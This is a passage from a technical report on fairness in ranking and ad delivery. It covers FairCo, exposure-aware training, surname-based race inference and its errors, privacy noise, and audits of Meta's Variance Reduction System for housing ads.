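| 4 to 6 | 0.011 to 0.018 | M M W M W W |
| 7 to 12 | 0.021 to 0.029 | M W M W M W |
| 13 | 0.031 | W M W M W M |

After that, the bonus stays close to 0.03, the difference between M1 and W1, and about 57% of the lists start with a man. FairCo therefore reaches the same mix as the linear program's merit rule without solving a linear program. With λ at 0.1, the second list would already start with a woman, but larger values of λ can make the order swing back and forth.

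Morik and colleagues prove that, for any positive λ, the average disparity after t requests shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Relevance lies between 0 and 1, so a bonus above 1 puts the whole group first, and its accumulated shortfall stops growing. Because the total is bounded, its average over t requests approaches zero. The proof assumes that merit estimates have settled and that moving a group to the top is enough to correct its shortfall.

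FairCo also has to estimate merit from clicks, which depend on position. It divides each click by the probability that the user looked at that rank. In the earlier example, W1 got 34 clicks in 100 searches from fourth place, where the position weight is 0.431. Dividing 34 by 0.431 gives about 79 clicks per 100 searches, which matches her score of 0.79. If the assumed weights are wrong, the merit estimates will be wrong too.

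In simulations with 30 news articles and users of differing politics, FairCo greatly reduced unfairness with a small loss of relevance. It did about as well as a linear program solved anew for each user, with much less computation. A test on 100 films from five production companies gave similar results, and also showed that making clicks proportional to merit could make exposure less fair. The simulated users looked at each rank with exactly the probability that the algorithm assumed, so the tests don't show how well it would work if that assumption were wrong.

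### Building exposure into the model

The methods so far adjust the scores of a finished model. Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, instead train the model to produce fair rankings. Their algorithm, Fair-PG-Rank, samples rankings, rates each for usefulness minus a penalty for unfair exposure, and adjusts the model to make the higher-rated ones more likely. Yadav and Du (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions*, add a correction for position bias so that the model can learn from clicks.

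Training-time methods require a platform to retrain the model whenever it changes the target. Li and Hong (2026), in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, leave the trained recommender unchanged and add a small neural network, with about 2,000 parameters, that outputs a correction to the score for each user and item. Training this network requires calculating how a slight change in scores would affect exposure, but in an ordinary sort, the order stays the same until one score passes another, then changes abruptly. Li and Hong therefore use a softened sort that gives each item a probability of landing at each rank, much like the table in the linear program.

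Training brings exposure closer to a target distribution, both between groups of providers and within each group, while penalizing any loss of ranking quality. Li and Hong measured ranking quality with NDCG, which divides a list's position-weighted relevance by the highest possible value, and inequality of exposure with the Gini coefficient. They tested the method on three public datasets, with brands or brewers as the providers.

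| Dataset | Providers | NDCG before and after | Loss of NDCG | Gini before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 196 | 0.100, 0.094 | 6% | 0.73, 0.63 |
| Amazon Movies & TV | 77 | 0.114, 0.107 | 6% | 0.77, 0.64 |
| RateBeer | 1,645 | 0.495, 0.428 | 13% | 0.94, 0.85 |

The method had the highest NDCG and the lowest Gini coefficient of all the fairness methods that Li and Hong compared. They describe the loss of accuracy as negligible, but a loss of 13%, or even 6%, is hard to call negligible. Exposure also remained very unequal. On Amazon Beauty, inequality got worse as measured by the coefficient of variation, which rose from 2.07 to 2.25. This measure gives more weight than the Gini coefficient to a few providers with very high exposure.

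Li and Hong divided providers into the top 20% by past exposure, the middle 60% and the bottom 20%. The most useful finding is that CPFair, a re-ranking method from 2022, moved exposure from the top group to the other two, but most of it went to a few providers in each. Li and Hong call this "pseudo-fairness". Their method also reduced inequality within the middle and bottom groups. Their group target is debatable, though, because it gives each group a third of the exposure. The middle group has three times as many providers as either of the others, so its average provider would get only a third as much as theirs.

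### Fair lists can add up to an unfair system

Making every list fair may leave exposure across the platform less equal than before. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with ten users and ten providers. The retrieval stage finds four candidates for each user, and the user looks only at the top-ranked one. Each provider is the best match for a different user, so sorting by relevance gives every provider exactly one impression.

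Provider J, however, is one of the four candidates for all ten users, usually ranked last. If the platform shuffles each list, J has a one in four chance of coming first for every user and can expect 2.5 impressions. A, B and C still expect one each, and the other six drop to 0.75. Total exposure is therefore unequal even though every candidate in a list has the same chance of coming first. Totals can become similarly unequal on a real platform that fills short candidate lists with popular items, because those items then appear in many lists despite being a poor match for most users.

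Bower and colleagues correct for this by giving an advantage to items that retrieval seldom selects. The software draws the first place at random in proportion to

α × e^(β × relevance) + 1 ÷ (number of candidate lists that include the item + α)

then draws the second place from the remaining items, and so on. If β rises along with α, a large α makes the order close to sorting by relevance. With α near zero, only rarity counts. Applied to the ten providers, that extreme setting reduces J's expected impressions from 2.5 to 1.01 and puts everyone else between 0.91 and 1.12.

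Bower and colleagues also simulated 2,000 users and 1,000 items, ten of which had low relevance but appeared in far more candidate lists than the rest. With full shuffling, the most-viewed 1% of items received more than 20% of all views. Random draws weighted only by relevance reduced this share to 6% at best, and the corrected draws reduced it to 2%. In a similar test on German credit records, no other method, including Fair-PG-Rank, got below 12%, while the corrected draws got below 3% with recommendations of the same quality. Bower and colleagues built the imbalance into both tests, so the results show what can happen but not how often. The correction is also limited because an item that appears in only one candidate list can't get more than one impression, however the platform ranks it.

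Bower and colleagues note that rules for group proportions don't have this problem, because a group with a fixed share of every list has the same share of the total. This holds only if the target is the same in every list, and LinkedIn's published target changes with each search. Suppose one search finds 20 women and 80 men, another finds 80 women and 20 men, and employers make the first search nine times as often as the second. If every list matches its pool exactly, women are half of the candidates but get 26% of the exposure. An audit would find this disparity only if it added up exposure across searches. Whether the disparity is unfair depends on whether the platform should answer for what employers search for.

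### What offline tests can measure

Most of these results come from offline tests, which replay stored data or simulate users. Such tests can show whether an algorithm reaches its target and how much predicted relevance is lost. The loss consistently depends on how far the target is from the original ranking. Marras, Boratto and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating Group Exposure for Item Providers in Recommendation*, re-ranked films from a dataset in which women directed 10% of the catalog and received 6% of the exposure. Raising their exposure toward 7%, the share of past ratings that went to their films, caused no measurable loss. The targets of 10% and 50% each reduced NDCG by up to 0.02, a relative loss of up to about 15%, since NDCG was only 0.13 to begin with.

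These percentages may be too high or too low. The test counts a recommendation as correct only if the user went on to rate or buy the item in the stored data. If an earlier system rarely showed films by women, recommending one to a user who would have enjoyed it can count as a mistake. This makes re-ranking look less accurate than it is. On the other hand, stored data can't show whether users would lose patience with a less relevant list and leave. LinkedIn's live test of DetGreedy found no significant change in recruiters' messages, but DetGreedy doesn't balance exposure over time.

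Offline tests are even less informative about providers, since exposure is only a proxy for what they want. Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* that people with few matches on a large dating platform were much more likely to leave within a month, and that the first few matches made the most difference. A rule like FairCo gives popular people more exposure because they have more merit. It would keep the most users only if popular people also needed more exposure to stay, and Kishimoto and colleagues see no reason to assume they do.

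## Estimating group membership that is not recorded

DetGreedy, FairCo and most of the other methods described so far require each candidate's group as input, which platforms often don't have. In the United States, consumer credit rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants their race, except for mortgages, where another law requires lenders to collect it. Many online platforms could ask but choose not to, because of privacy concerns and the risk that someone misuses the answers.

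Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, describe what companies do when they have no record of users' group membership. Meta and LinkedIn invite users to state their group voluntarily. LinkedIn also infers gender from first names and age from graduation dates. Airbnb pays people to judge users' race from names and photographs. This suits its purpose because a host who discriminates acts on the same impression. The usual method of estimating race in the United States combines a person's surname with their address. Lenders, health insurers and regulators use it, and so does Meta in its advertising system.

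### Surname and neighborhood

The method is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each group, it calculates

(group's share of people with the surname × group's share of the neighborhood) ÷ group's share of the population

and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The division is needed because both shares in the numerator already reflect how common the group is nationally.

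Suppose the population is 12% Black, 58% White and 30% other. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017), more than 87% of people named Washington are Black. Assume that 5% are White and 8% are other. For someone named Washington in a neighborhood that is 5% Black, 85% White and 10% other, the formula gives 0.36 for Black, 0.07 for White and 0.03 for other. These values sum to 0.46, so the probability that this person is Black is 0.36 ÷ 0.46, or 78%. The table adds an invented surname whose holders are 30% Black, 60% White and 10% other.

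| Surname | Neighborhood | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 5% Black, 85% White | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| Invented surname | 5% Black, 85% White | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| Invented surname | 60% Black, 30% White | 81% | 17% | 2% |

If a platform assigns each person to their most likely group, its errors will depend on where people live. It will label every Black person with the invented surname as White in the first neighborhood and as Black in the second.

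BISG assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, point out that Korean and Vietnamese Americans, for example, have different surnames and often live in different places, though the census counts both as Asian. The census tables also leave out surnames with fewer than 100 bearers, which cover about 10% of the population. For these people, BISG can use only their neighborhood. In Florida and North Carolina, the tables omit the surnames of 16% to 18% of Asian voters but only 6% to 11% of White voters. For missing surnames, Dasanaike and Imai use a neural network that predicts race from the name itself, which improves the results most for Hispanic and Asian voters.

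Surname changes at marriage also cause errors. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, tested a version of BISG that also uses first names on voters in six southern states who had reported their race. It labeled 55% of Asian women correctly, compared with 65% of Asian men, partly because many women had taken the surname of a husband of another race. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and shared the new one with a man of another race, the method labeled 11% correctly by their current surname and 51% by their earlier one. A platform that used such labels to help Asian or Hispanic candidates would miss more of the women than the men.

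### Meeting the target on paper

Suppose a platform fills 100 places with 50 people it has labeled as minority and 50 it has labeled as majority. The number of places that actually go to minority members depends on how the labeling errors are divided between those two sets of 50.

| Wrong labels among "minority" | Wrong labels among "majority" | Actual minority members in 100 places |
|---|---|---|
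| 10% | 10% | 50 |
| 40% | 40% | 50 |
| 40% | 10% | 35 |

The errors in the first two rows cancel, regardless of their size. In the last row, 20 majority members hold places meant for the minority, but only five minority members hold places meant for the majority. The platform's records show a 50–50 split in all three cases.

In practice, error rates usually differ between groups. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, used software to infer the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters from their names and locations. The software labeled 65% of Black voters correctly and 32% as White, while it labeled 7% of White voters as Black. The 74% accuracy that Xin and colleagues report for Black voters is the share of people labeled Black who are Black.

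Labeling errors also distort a target based on the candidate pool. With those two error rates, a platform with 300 Black and 700 White candidates counts 253 Black candidates (204 correctly and 49 wrongly), so it sets a target of 25% instead of 30%. In this example, only high scorers can make a list of 100, and 20% of the White candidates but only 10% of the Black candidates score high, perhaps because the score is biased. Of the roughly 30 high scorers labeled Black, about ten are White. Re-ranking puts 25 people labeled Black on the list, but only 22 Black candidates get a place, including those labeled White. Sorting by score would have included 18 Black candidates, and re-ranking with correct labels would have included 30, so the errors remove about two-thirds of the benefit to Black candidates.

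An audit that relies on the same labels will also tend to understate the original disparity. Here the true gap in the chance of scoring high is 10 percentage points, but between the labeled groups it is 6.8. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, prove that

measured gap = true gap × (1 − wrong share of one label − wrong share of the other)

provided that, within a race and location, the outcome is unrelated to the name. It is better to skip the labels and average the probabilities. In Florida's voter file, counting labels overstated the White share of voters by 5.8 percentage points, whereas averaging probabilities understated it by 1.4. Jaenich, Moreo and Fabris (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, likewise estimated the makeup of rankings more accurately by correcting the counts than by taking predicted labels at face value.

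The measured gap can also be too large. Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. Mislabeling voters' race should have shrunk the premium gap between Black and White voters by 36%, but the gap was 29% larger than with self-reported race. Location affects both the labels and the premiums, so the people the software labels Black disproportionately live in areas with high premiums.

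### Re-ranking with inferred labels

In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested DetConstSort, one of LinkedIn's published algorithms, with such labels. They first simulated populations of three or four groups and varied the accuracy of the labels. Fairness worsened as accuracy fell, and for some populations the re-ranked list was less fair than the original.

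Ghosh and colleagues then re-ranked 3,251 chess players by rating, 3,308 startup founders by money raised and 1,115 equestrians by rating. Each person's gender was self-reported, and crowd workers judged race from photographs. They compared re-ranking based on these labels with re-ranking based on the output of four sets of inference tools, three that used names and one that used faces.

For the chess players, all four inferred versions were much less fair than the one with the better labels, and one was less fair than no re-ranking. That version had labeled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White. The algorithm then gave places meant for Hispanic men to men who were not Hispanic, and actual Hispanic men had less representation than before re-ranking. Among the founders, the tools labeled five people as Hispanic men, and all five were White or Asian. The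 equestrian results were better on average, but some White women rose sharply in the ranking because a tool had labeled them as Asian men.

These groups were tiny, so a few errors could decide the result, and a larger pool might give steadier results. But groups this small are often the ones a fairness rule is meant to help. Re-ranking also hardly changed the lists' usefulness, whether or not it made them fairer, so a company that monitored only usefulness would not have noticed whether fairness had improved. Ghosh and colleagues advise against re-ranking on inferred labels unless the labels are extremely accurate.

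### Counting probabilities instead of people

Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, propose a correction that never assigns anyone to a group. A candidate with a 60% chance of belonging to the minority counts as 0.6 of a minority member. For every group and every k, the ranking must satisfy

sum of the first k candidates' probabilities of belonging to the group ≤ group's limit for k places × (1 + allowance)

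The allowance is needed because nobody can guarantee the actual count. If everyone has a 50% chance of being a woman, the first two places go to people of the same gender half the time, whatever the order. Chance matters less in longer lists. The number of women typically differs from the expected number by about 20% in a list of 25 and 10% in a list of 100. The allowance therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the length of the list, and Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that no method can do much better. Their algorithm finds the most useful ranking by solving a linear program and rounding the solution to a single list.

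In the earlier example, where 40% of minority labels and 10% of majority labels are wrong, getting 50 expected minority members among 100 people requires 80 people labeled minority and 20 labeled majority (80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.1 = 50). The group totals are then right on average, but 32 of the 80 belong to the majority and may have moved up because they were mislabeled.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi simulated lists of 25 with the same two error rates. Sorting by score alone reached about 0.75 on an index where 1 means equal representation throughout the list. Three methods that treat the labels as correct, including DetGreedy, did worse than this under strict targets, reaching at most 0.68. The new method reached 0.81 and kept at least 98% of the usefulness. Its lead was smaller on real data. It reached 0.81 for image searches, where the other methods reached at most 0.77, and 0.67 for the chess players,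 compared with 0.61.

The method depends on good probabilities, and those in both real datasets were poor. Of the images that the classifier gave a 25% to 50% chance of showing a man, more than 75% showed one. The probabilities must also account for candidates' scores. In the example with 300 Black candidates, 81% of all candidates labeled Black are Black, but only 68% of the high scorers with that label are. A platform that used the 81% figure would get almost the same list as before, with 22 Black candidates. Ghosh and colleagues object that this kind of correction is fair only on average over many lists, which they consider unacceptable in high-stakes settings such as hiring.

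### Correcting an outside audit

Outside auditors of advertising usually have even less data, because platforms report only totals. In Imana and colleagues' method, an auditor picks an audience, half labeled Black and half labeled White, and targets it with two ads at the same time, one that the platform might skew and one that is neutral. The measured skew is the difference between the two ads in the Black share of recipients.

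Suppose the platform shows the first ad to 8.7% of Black and 11.3% of White users, and the second to 10% of both. With correct labels, the measured skew is 6.5 percentage points. In a North Carolina sample, Imana and colleagues found that 47% of the people BISG labeled Black were White, and 14% of those it labeled White were Black. Errors at these rates would reduce the measured skew to about 2.2 points. If each ad reaches 1,000 people, an auditor needs a measured skew of about 3.7 points for statistical significance, so the auditor would miss the skew.

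Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, label errors always shrink the measured skew and never create one on average. Their correction uses known error rates to estimate the platform's actual delivery rates, and in simulations it detected skews that the uncorrected test missed. But it accounts only for average errors. It also magnifies both real and chance differences between the ads, so an auditor who then applies the usual significance test may find skew too often.

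### What privacy noise adds

Companies that do hold group data often add random noise to their counts, so that nobody can work out one person's group from the results. The standard form of this protection is differential privacy. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, give the size of the noise that Meta adds to impression counts:

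standard deviation = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) ÷ ε

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows a small chance that the guarantee fails. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 impressions. But Meta counts impressions in batches and adds new noise to each, so after 20 batches the standard deviation is about 43. If a group received 100 of an ad's 1,000 impressions, its measured share would then typically be off by about 4 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a single count. Half-L1 adds up absolute differences, so noise can make a balanced ad appear unbalanced.

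The errors are largest, relative to the count, for small groups. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) found that adjusting the counts after noise is added can increase the unfairness. For example, replacing negative counts with zero overstates small groups on average. The inputs to BISG have this problem too. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* offers researchers a version of its name tables that retains the negative counts produced by its privacy protection.

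A platform can instead randomize each person's label before storing it. The error rate is then known exactly, which suits Mehrotra and Vishnoi's method, but the labels are still unreliable for small groups. If 10% of users belong to a minority and the platform randomly flips a quarter of all labels, 75% of the people labeled as minority will belong to the majority.

### The dispute over collecting group data

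The simplest remedy for bad group labels is to ask people which group they belong to. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) argues that without this data, auditors can't tell who benefited, who was harmed or whether a correction worked. US law requires mortgage lenders to collect data on race, but for other credit, regulators have had to infer it. From 2013 they used BISG in a series of cases against car lenders, and critics questioned whether estimates could justify such large penalties.

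One objection to holding group data is that a system without it can't use it to discriminate. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) calls this standard "fairness under unawareness". This is a weak defense for a ranking, because other parts of a profile can reveal a person's group, as LinkedIn's engineers found with gender. The privacy objection is stronger, because a company that stores people's race or religion can leak it, misuse it or be forced to hand it over, and the people at greatest risk may be those the data was meant to protect.

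This objection also applies to inference. A user who declines to answer a survey can still have their group inferred from their surname, and Imana and colleagues note that inferred attributes may count as personal data requiring consent under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. The tools are also spreading. Chasalow and colleagues replace census tables with lists of typical names, which a language model can write, and they test the method on tasks that include predicting religious sect in Lebanon. This would let researchers measure disparities in countries without such tables, but would also help anyone who wanted to single out members of a sect.

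As a compromise, LinkedIn has combined BISG probabilities with a small survey of self-reported race (Osoba, He and colleagues, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, 2026). Encryption and differential privacy let the company measure disparities among both candidates and viewers without showing its analysts anyone's race. According to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), the company had considered storing encrypted survey answers and decrypting them for each measurement.

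Measurement needs only group totals, but DetGreedy needs each candidate's group label to fill the next place. A platform that won't hold individual labels could shuffle candidates with nearly equal scores, which gives the six candidates equal exposure on average without using their gender. Shuffling doesn't help when one group's scores are far lower. Ghosh and colleagues favor collecting the data carefully, but warn that the categories on the form limit who can benefit. If people are reluctant to answer or their answers could be misused, they say designers should ask whether an algorithm should rank people in that setting at all.

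## Meta's bid adjustments for housing ads, and what audits found

Meta's advertising system measures the gender and estimated racial makeup of an ad's audience, then raises or lowers the ad's bid for individual users without giving the bidding software those users' gender or estimated race.

Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to settle a lawsuit. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the department sued in June 2022, alleging that the algorithms that choose which Facebook users see housing ads relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. An advertiser can target an ad at everyone in a city and still reach mostly women or mostly White people, because the platform shows it to the users it predicts will respond. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled at once, paying a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act at the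 time. Meta also chose to extend VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement does not cover.

### What the system measures

VRS starts with an ad's eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Timmaraju and colleagues, who built the system at Meta, define two shares for each group:

eligible ratio = ad impressions of any kind that the group's eligible members received ÷ ad impressions of any kind that the whole eligible audience received

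delivery ratio = this ad's impressions to the group ÷ all of this ad's impressions

The eligible ratios are the target distribution, and delivery variance is the half-L1 distance between them and the delivery ratios.

Suppose a landlord's ad has an eligible audience of 500 men, who saw 400 ads each in the past month, and 500 women, who saw 600 each. The eligible ratios are 40% for men and 60% for women. If men receive 30% of the ad's impressions, the delivery variance is 10%, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratios.

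Men are half of this audience, but their target is 40% because they saw fewer ads. A group that spends less time on Meta's platforms therefore gets a lower target for housing ads, even if its members need housing just as much.

Timmaraju and colleagues chose this baseline because it reflects whom the advertiser wants to reach and because the targeting doesn't depend on Meta's ranking algorithms. Meta's policies already limit how housing advertisers can target. Matching the eligible audience resembles equal opportunity if targeting works like a qualification, but it is closer to demographic parity if targeting is only a rough guess at who might be interested. The baseline still depends partly on Meta, whose choices affect how many ads a person saw last month.

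VRS calculates delivery variance separately for gender, which users report themselves, and for race, which Meta estimates from surnames and ZIP codes. It uses four racial categories: Black, Hispanic, White and other.

### How the controller changes a bid

Whenever a user is about to reach a space for an ad, Meta runs an auction among the ads that could fill it. Each housing ad competes with

total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality bid

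The advertiser's bid represents what an impression is worth to the advertiser. Meta's software usually sets it, within a budget the advertiser chooses. The quality bid reflects how the ad affects the user's experience. VRS can change only the multiplier, which is otherwise 1.

A program called the controller decides whether to intervene. One of its inputs is a list of numbers that summarizes the user's activity. A separate model, trained to predict clicks, produces this list. Meta doesn't give that model gender, race or anything derived from them. Another input to the controller indicates whether each group is above or below its eligible ratio for the ad, but not by how much, so the controller treats a shortfall of one percentage point like a shortfall of 30. FairCo, by contrast, gives a group a larger bonus as its shortfall grows.

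Meta trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. For privacy reasons, the system updates its noisy group counts only after each batch of impressions, so the reward also comes once per batch:

reward = new impressions to groups below their eligible ratio − new impressions to groups above it

Men are below their eligible ratio for the landlord's ad, so if 13 of the next 20 impressions go to men and 7 to women, the reward is 6. You can't tell from the reward which impressions were the right ones, so Meta trains a neural network to assign a value to each impression, with the values in a batch adding up to the batch's reward. Over many batches, the network learns which patterns of activity tend to lead to a positive reward when a given group is short of impressions.

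The controller therefore never receives anyone's gender or race, which protects users from having a label attached to them. But it can work only if people's activity gives some indication of these attributes, so it still uses information about group membership indirectly.

VRS has one controller for gender and another for race, and each votes on whether to raise the bid. VRS raises it only if both vote to do so, and a tie means no adjustment. A second version, which can also lower bids, replaces "no adjustment" with a reduction. Suppose an ad has had too few Black viewers and too many women. For a Black woman, the race controller would vote to raise the bid and the gender controller would not. Under the published rules, the second version would then lower the bid, making her less likely to see the ad even though it has had too few Black viewers.

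Meta used past auctions to set two fixed multipliers. The upward one is high enough to bring a housing ad to the top about 40% of the time, and the downward one is low enough to send an ad to the bottom about 85% of the time. The system is therefore better at taking impressions away from one group than at winning them for another. For example, an ad with an advertiser's bid of 4 and a quality bid of 2 needs a multiplier of 1.5 on the advertiser's bid to match a leading competitor's total of 8. A multiplier of 1.3 would raise the ad's total from 6 to 7.2, and it would still lose.

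### Coverage targets and compliance reviews

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose delivery variance stays within 5% or 10% over a four-month period, but doesn't require every ad to match its eligible audience. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions don't count. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the targets in January 2023 and raised them in stages during that year.

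Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) is the consultancy's fifth review of Meta's compliance. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, and the Justice Department approved the choice. The table combines this review's figures for May to August 2024 with those from the first review, in 2023, and the fourth, for January to April 2024. All figures are for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

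| Delivery variance | Final target | First review | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, at most 10% | 91.7% | 89.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Gender, at most 5% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 77.2% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 56.7% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

The results in the first review were below the final targets but above the lower targets that applied at the time. For example, the first target for race variance of at most 10% was 72.2%. Meta met every target in all five reviews.

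Guidehouse recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its results matched Meta's figures exactly. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals themselves. Guidehouse also tested Meta's sampling and race estimation on ten million simulated users, and both worked as Meta had described. It did not run its own ads, and Meta does not give it data on what advertisers paid.

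The reviews found that, in early 2024, Meta's calculation left out some housing ads that advertisers had also tagged as job or credit ads, even though VRS had adjusted them. Meta still met the targets when Guidehouse included these ads. In mid-2024, the reviews found some ads with inconsistent impression counts or samples that were too small. Guidehouse counted all of these ads as failures, which lowered race coverage at the 10% threshold only from 85.5% to 85.3%.

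The method of estimating race may matter more. Meta assigns a user to a racial group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. When Guidehouse raised this cutoff to 60% in its invented data, coverage rose by about two percentage points on some measures and fell by a similar amount on another. In early 2024, Meta met its race targets with 1.3 to 3.3 points to spare, so a different cutoff could have made it miss the target it met most narrowly. Guidehouse considered the 50% cutoff reasonable because it is common practice.

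### Meta's two-week test

Some ads would have matched their eligible audience without VRS, so coverage figures don't measure its effect. To measure it, Timmaraju and colleagues ran a two-week experiment on Meta's live system, comparing ads under each version of VRS with a control group. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, they calculated the share with a delivery variance above 10%. The table shows how far that share fell, along with the results of an earlier simulation.

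| Version | Gender, live | Race, live | Gender, simulated | Race, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 54% | 30% | 84% | 51% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 76% | 54% | 92% | 68% |

These are relative reductions. If 40% of ads had been over the race threshold without VRS, a 54% reduction would have left about 18% over it. Timmaraju and colleagues don't give the share in the control group, but the compliance reviews allow a rough estimate. In mid-2024, 6.3% of ads with at least 300 impressions were over the 10% threshold for gender, and 16.2% were over it for race. If VRS was as effective then as in the test, about 27% and 35% would have been over it without the system. Most housing ads would therefore have met the threshold without VRS, and VRS would have raised the share meeting it for race from roughly 65% to 84%.

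The live results were weaker than the simulated ones. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the infrastructure needed to run VRS on a live platform and to the simulator's imperfect imitation of real auctions. The version that can lower bids did considerably better in both settings. As with LinkedIn's test of DetGreedy, however, the reported outcome is the quantity the system was designed to improve. Timmaraju and colleagues don't report whether VRS changed the number of people who saw an ad or what advertisers paid to reach them.

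### An outside audit with paired ads

Reach and cost were among the main subjects of the first fully independent audit. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, used only the tools available to any advertiser. They ran each ad twice, once tagged as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and once untagged. Running a real housing ad without the tag would have broken Meta's rules, so they used ads for other things:

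- a hair product and a golf ad, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women and White men respectively
- two universities, whose ads had shown racial skew in earlier research
- an insurance ad and a financial ad

Each ad had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter file, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, so the team took only Black voters from some media markets and only White voters from others, and inferred race from location. The team tested six ads separately for race and gender, with three repetitions, which gave 36 pairs.

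For race, delivery variance was above 10% in all 18 untagged ads and below 10% in all 18 tagged ones, including 15 where it was below 5%. For gender, variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 untagged ads, and VRS reduced it further in some cases. The difference between tagged and untagged ads for race was larger than in Meta's own test, but the auditors had picked ads that were likely to be skewed.

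Across all pairs, tagged ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per 1,000 people reached. These are nearly the same finding because the budget was fixed. Most but not all pairs followed this pattern. The tagged and untagged ads went to different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, and differences in competition from other advertisers could have affected individual pairs.

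The variance results depend on the eligible ratio, which the auditors could not observe. They estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of all ads that ran with VRS, which gave 42% Black and 58% White, and 45% men and 55% women. This favors a finding of low variance under VRS, because it compares those ads with their own average. If VRS had missed its true target by the same amount every time, the method would not have detected the error.

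Meta's match counts provide a separate check on the baseline. Meta can't match every name on an advertiser's list to an account, but it reports approximately how many it has matched. From these counts, Imana and colleagues estimated that the audience Meta could reach was 43% Black and 57% White, and 45% men and 55% women. These percentages are based on people, while the eligible ratio is based on impressions, but the figures are close enough to make a large error in the baseline unlikely.

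### Weaker effects on job and credit ads

Imana and colleagues also tagged the hair product ad as a job ad and as a credit ad. The table gives the approximate share of impressions that went to Black users and how far each share was from two possible targets.

| Tag | Black users' share | Distance from 42% | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60–65% | 18–23 points | 10–15 points |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2 points | 6–7 points |
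| Job or credit | 55–60% | 13–18 points | 5–10 points |

The job and credit versions were well over the 10% threshold when measured against the estimated target of 42%, and not much better than the untagged ad. If the target had been 50%, they would have come about as close to it as the housing version did, so this finding depends heavily on the estimated baseline. The match counts support a target of 42% or 43%.

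Meta had said that it uses the same framework for housing, job and credit ads, but it has no legal obligation to meet the housing targets for job and credit ads and has not published other targets for them. The audit suggests that Meta applied a looser standard to those ads, though the evidence comes from one ad with three repetitions per category. The ad's content probably doesn't explain the difference, since the housing version showed the same hair product.

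### When neither group gains

One group can gain reach even when total reach falls. Suppose an untagged ad reaches 600 Black and 400 White users, and VRS shifts the audience to 43% Black and 57% White while reducing total reach by 10%. The ad then reaches 387 Black users and 513 White users, 113 more from the group that had been under-served. If total reach instead falls by 30%, the ad reaches 301 Black and 399 White users. Delivery variance drops from 17% to zero in both cases, but in the second, Black users lose about half of their exposure and White users gain nothing. Reducing a disparity by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other is known as leveling down.

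Imana and colleagues looked for leveling down in the six pairs of hair product ads. In four pairs, both groups had lower reach under VRS. In a fifth, one group's reach fell substantially without a corresponding gain for the other. All three gender tests showed leveling down, compared with one of the three race tests, where the imbalance to correct was larger. These results come from the corrected version of the paper, which fixes an error in the figures for men.

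Six pairs of ads for one product can't show how often this happens to housing ads. Larger campaigns may also behave differently. VRS took a few hours to have an effect, so a one-day ad spent part of its budget before the adjustment began. A campaign that runs for weeks gives the controller much longer to correct an imbalance. The housing tag may also affect delivery in some other way, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of VRS.

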